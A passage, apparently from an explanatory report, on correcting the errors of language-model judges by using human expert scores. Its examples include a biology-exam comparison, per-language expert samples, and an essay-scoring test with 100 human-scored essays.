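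The error grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a poor judge. In an extreme case, Fiedler compared two language models' answers to biology exam questions. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and using the same correction for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to correct errors for many groups at once, including groups nobody has named in advance. The method has been tested on choices between pairs of answers, and its guarantee covers only groups whose errors show up in the information available about each item. Since a team knows each prompt's language, drawing a separate expert sample for each language is simpler.

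Separate samples adjust the judge to the standard of each language's experts, so the panels still need links like those in the five-language design. The team also has to correct each criterion separately, because errors can cancel out in a total, as they did in the CAGE check.

Even a well-designed sample of human scores corrects a judge's average much better than its individual scores. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to shift each judge's scores by a fixed amount, but the typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheaper judges had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the correction it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones. A team could use corrected scores to compare two large batches of prompts, but it would still need experts to decide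 whether to keep a particular prompt.
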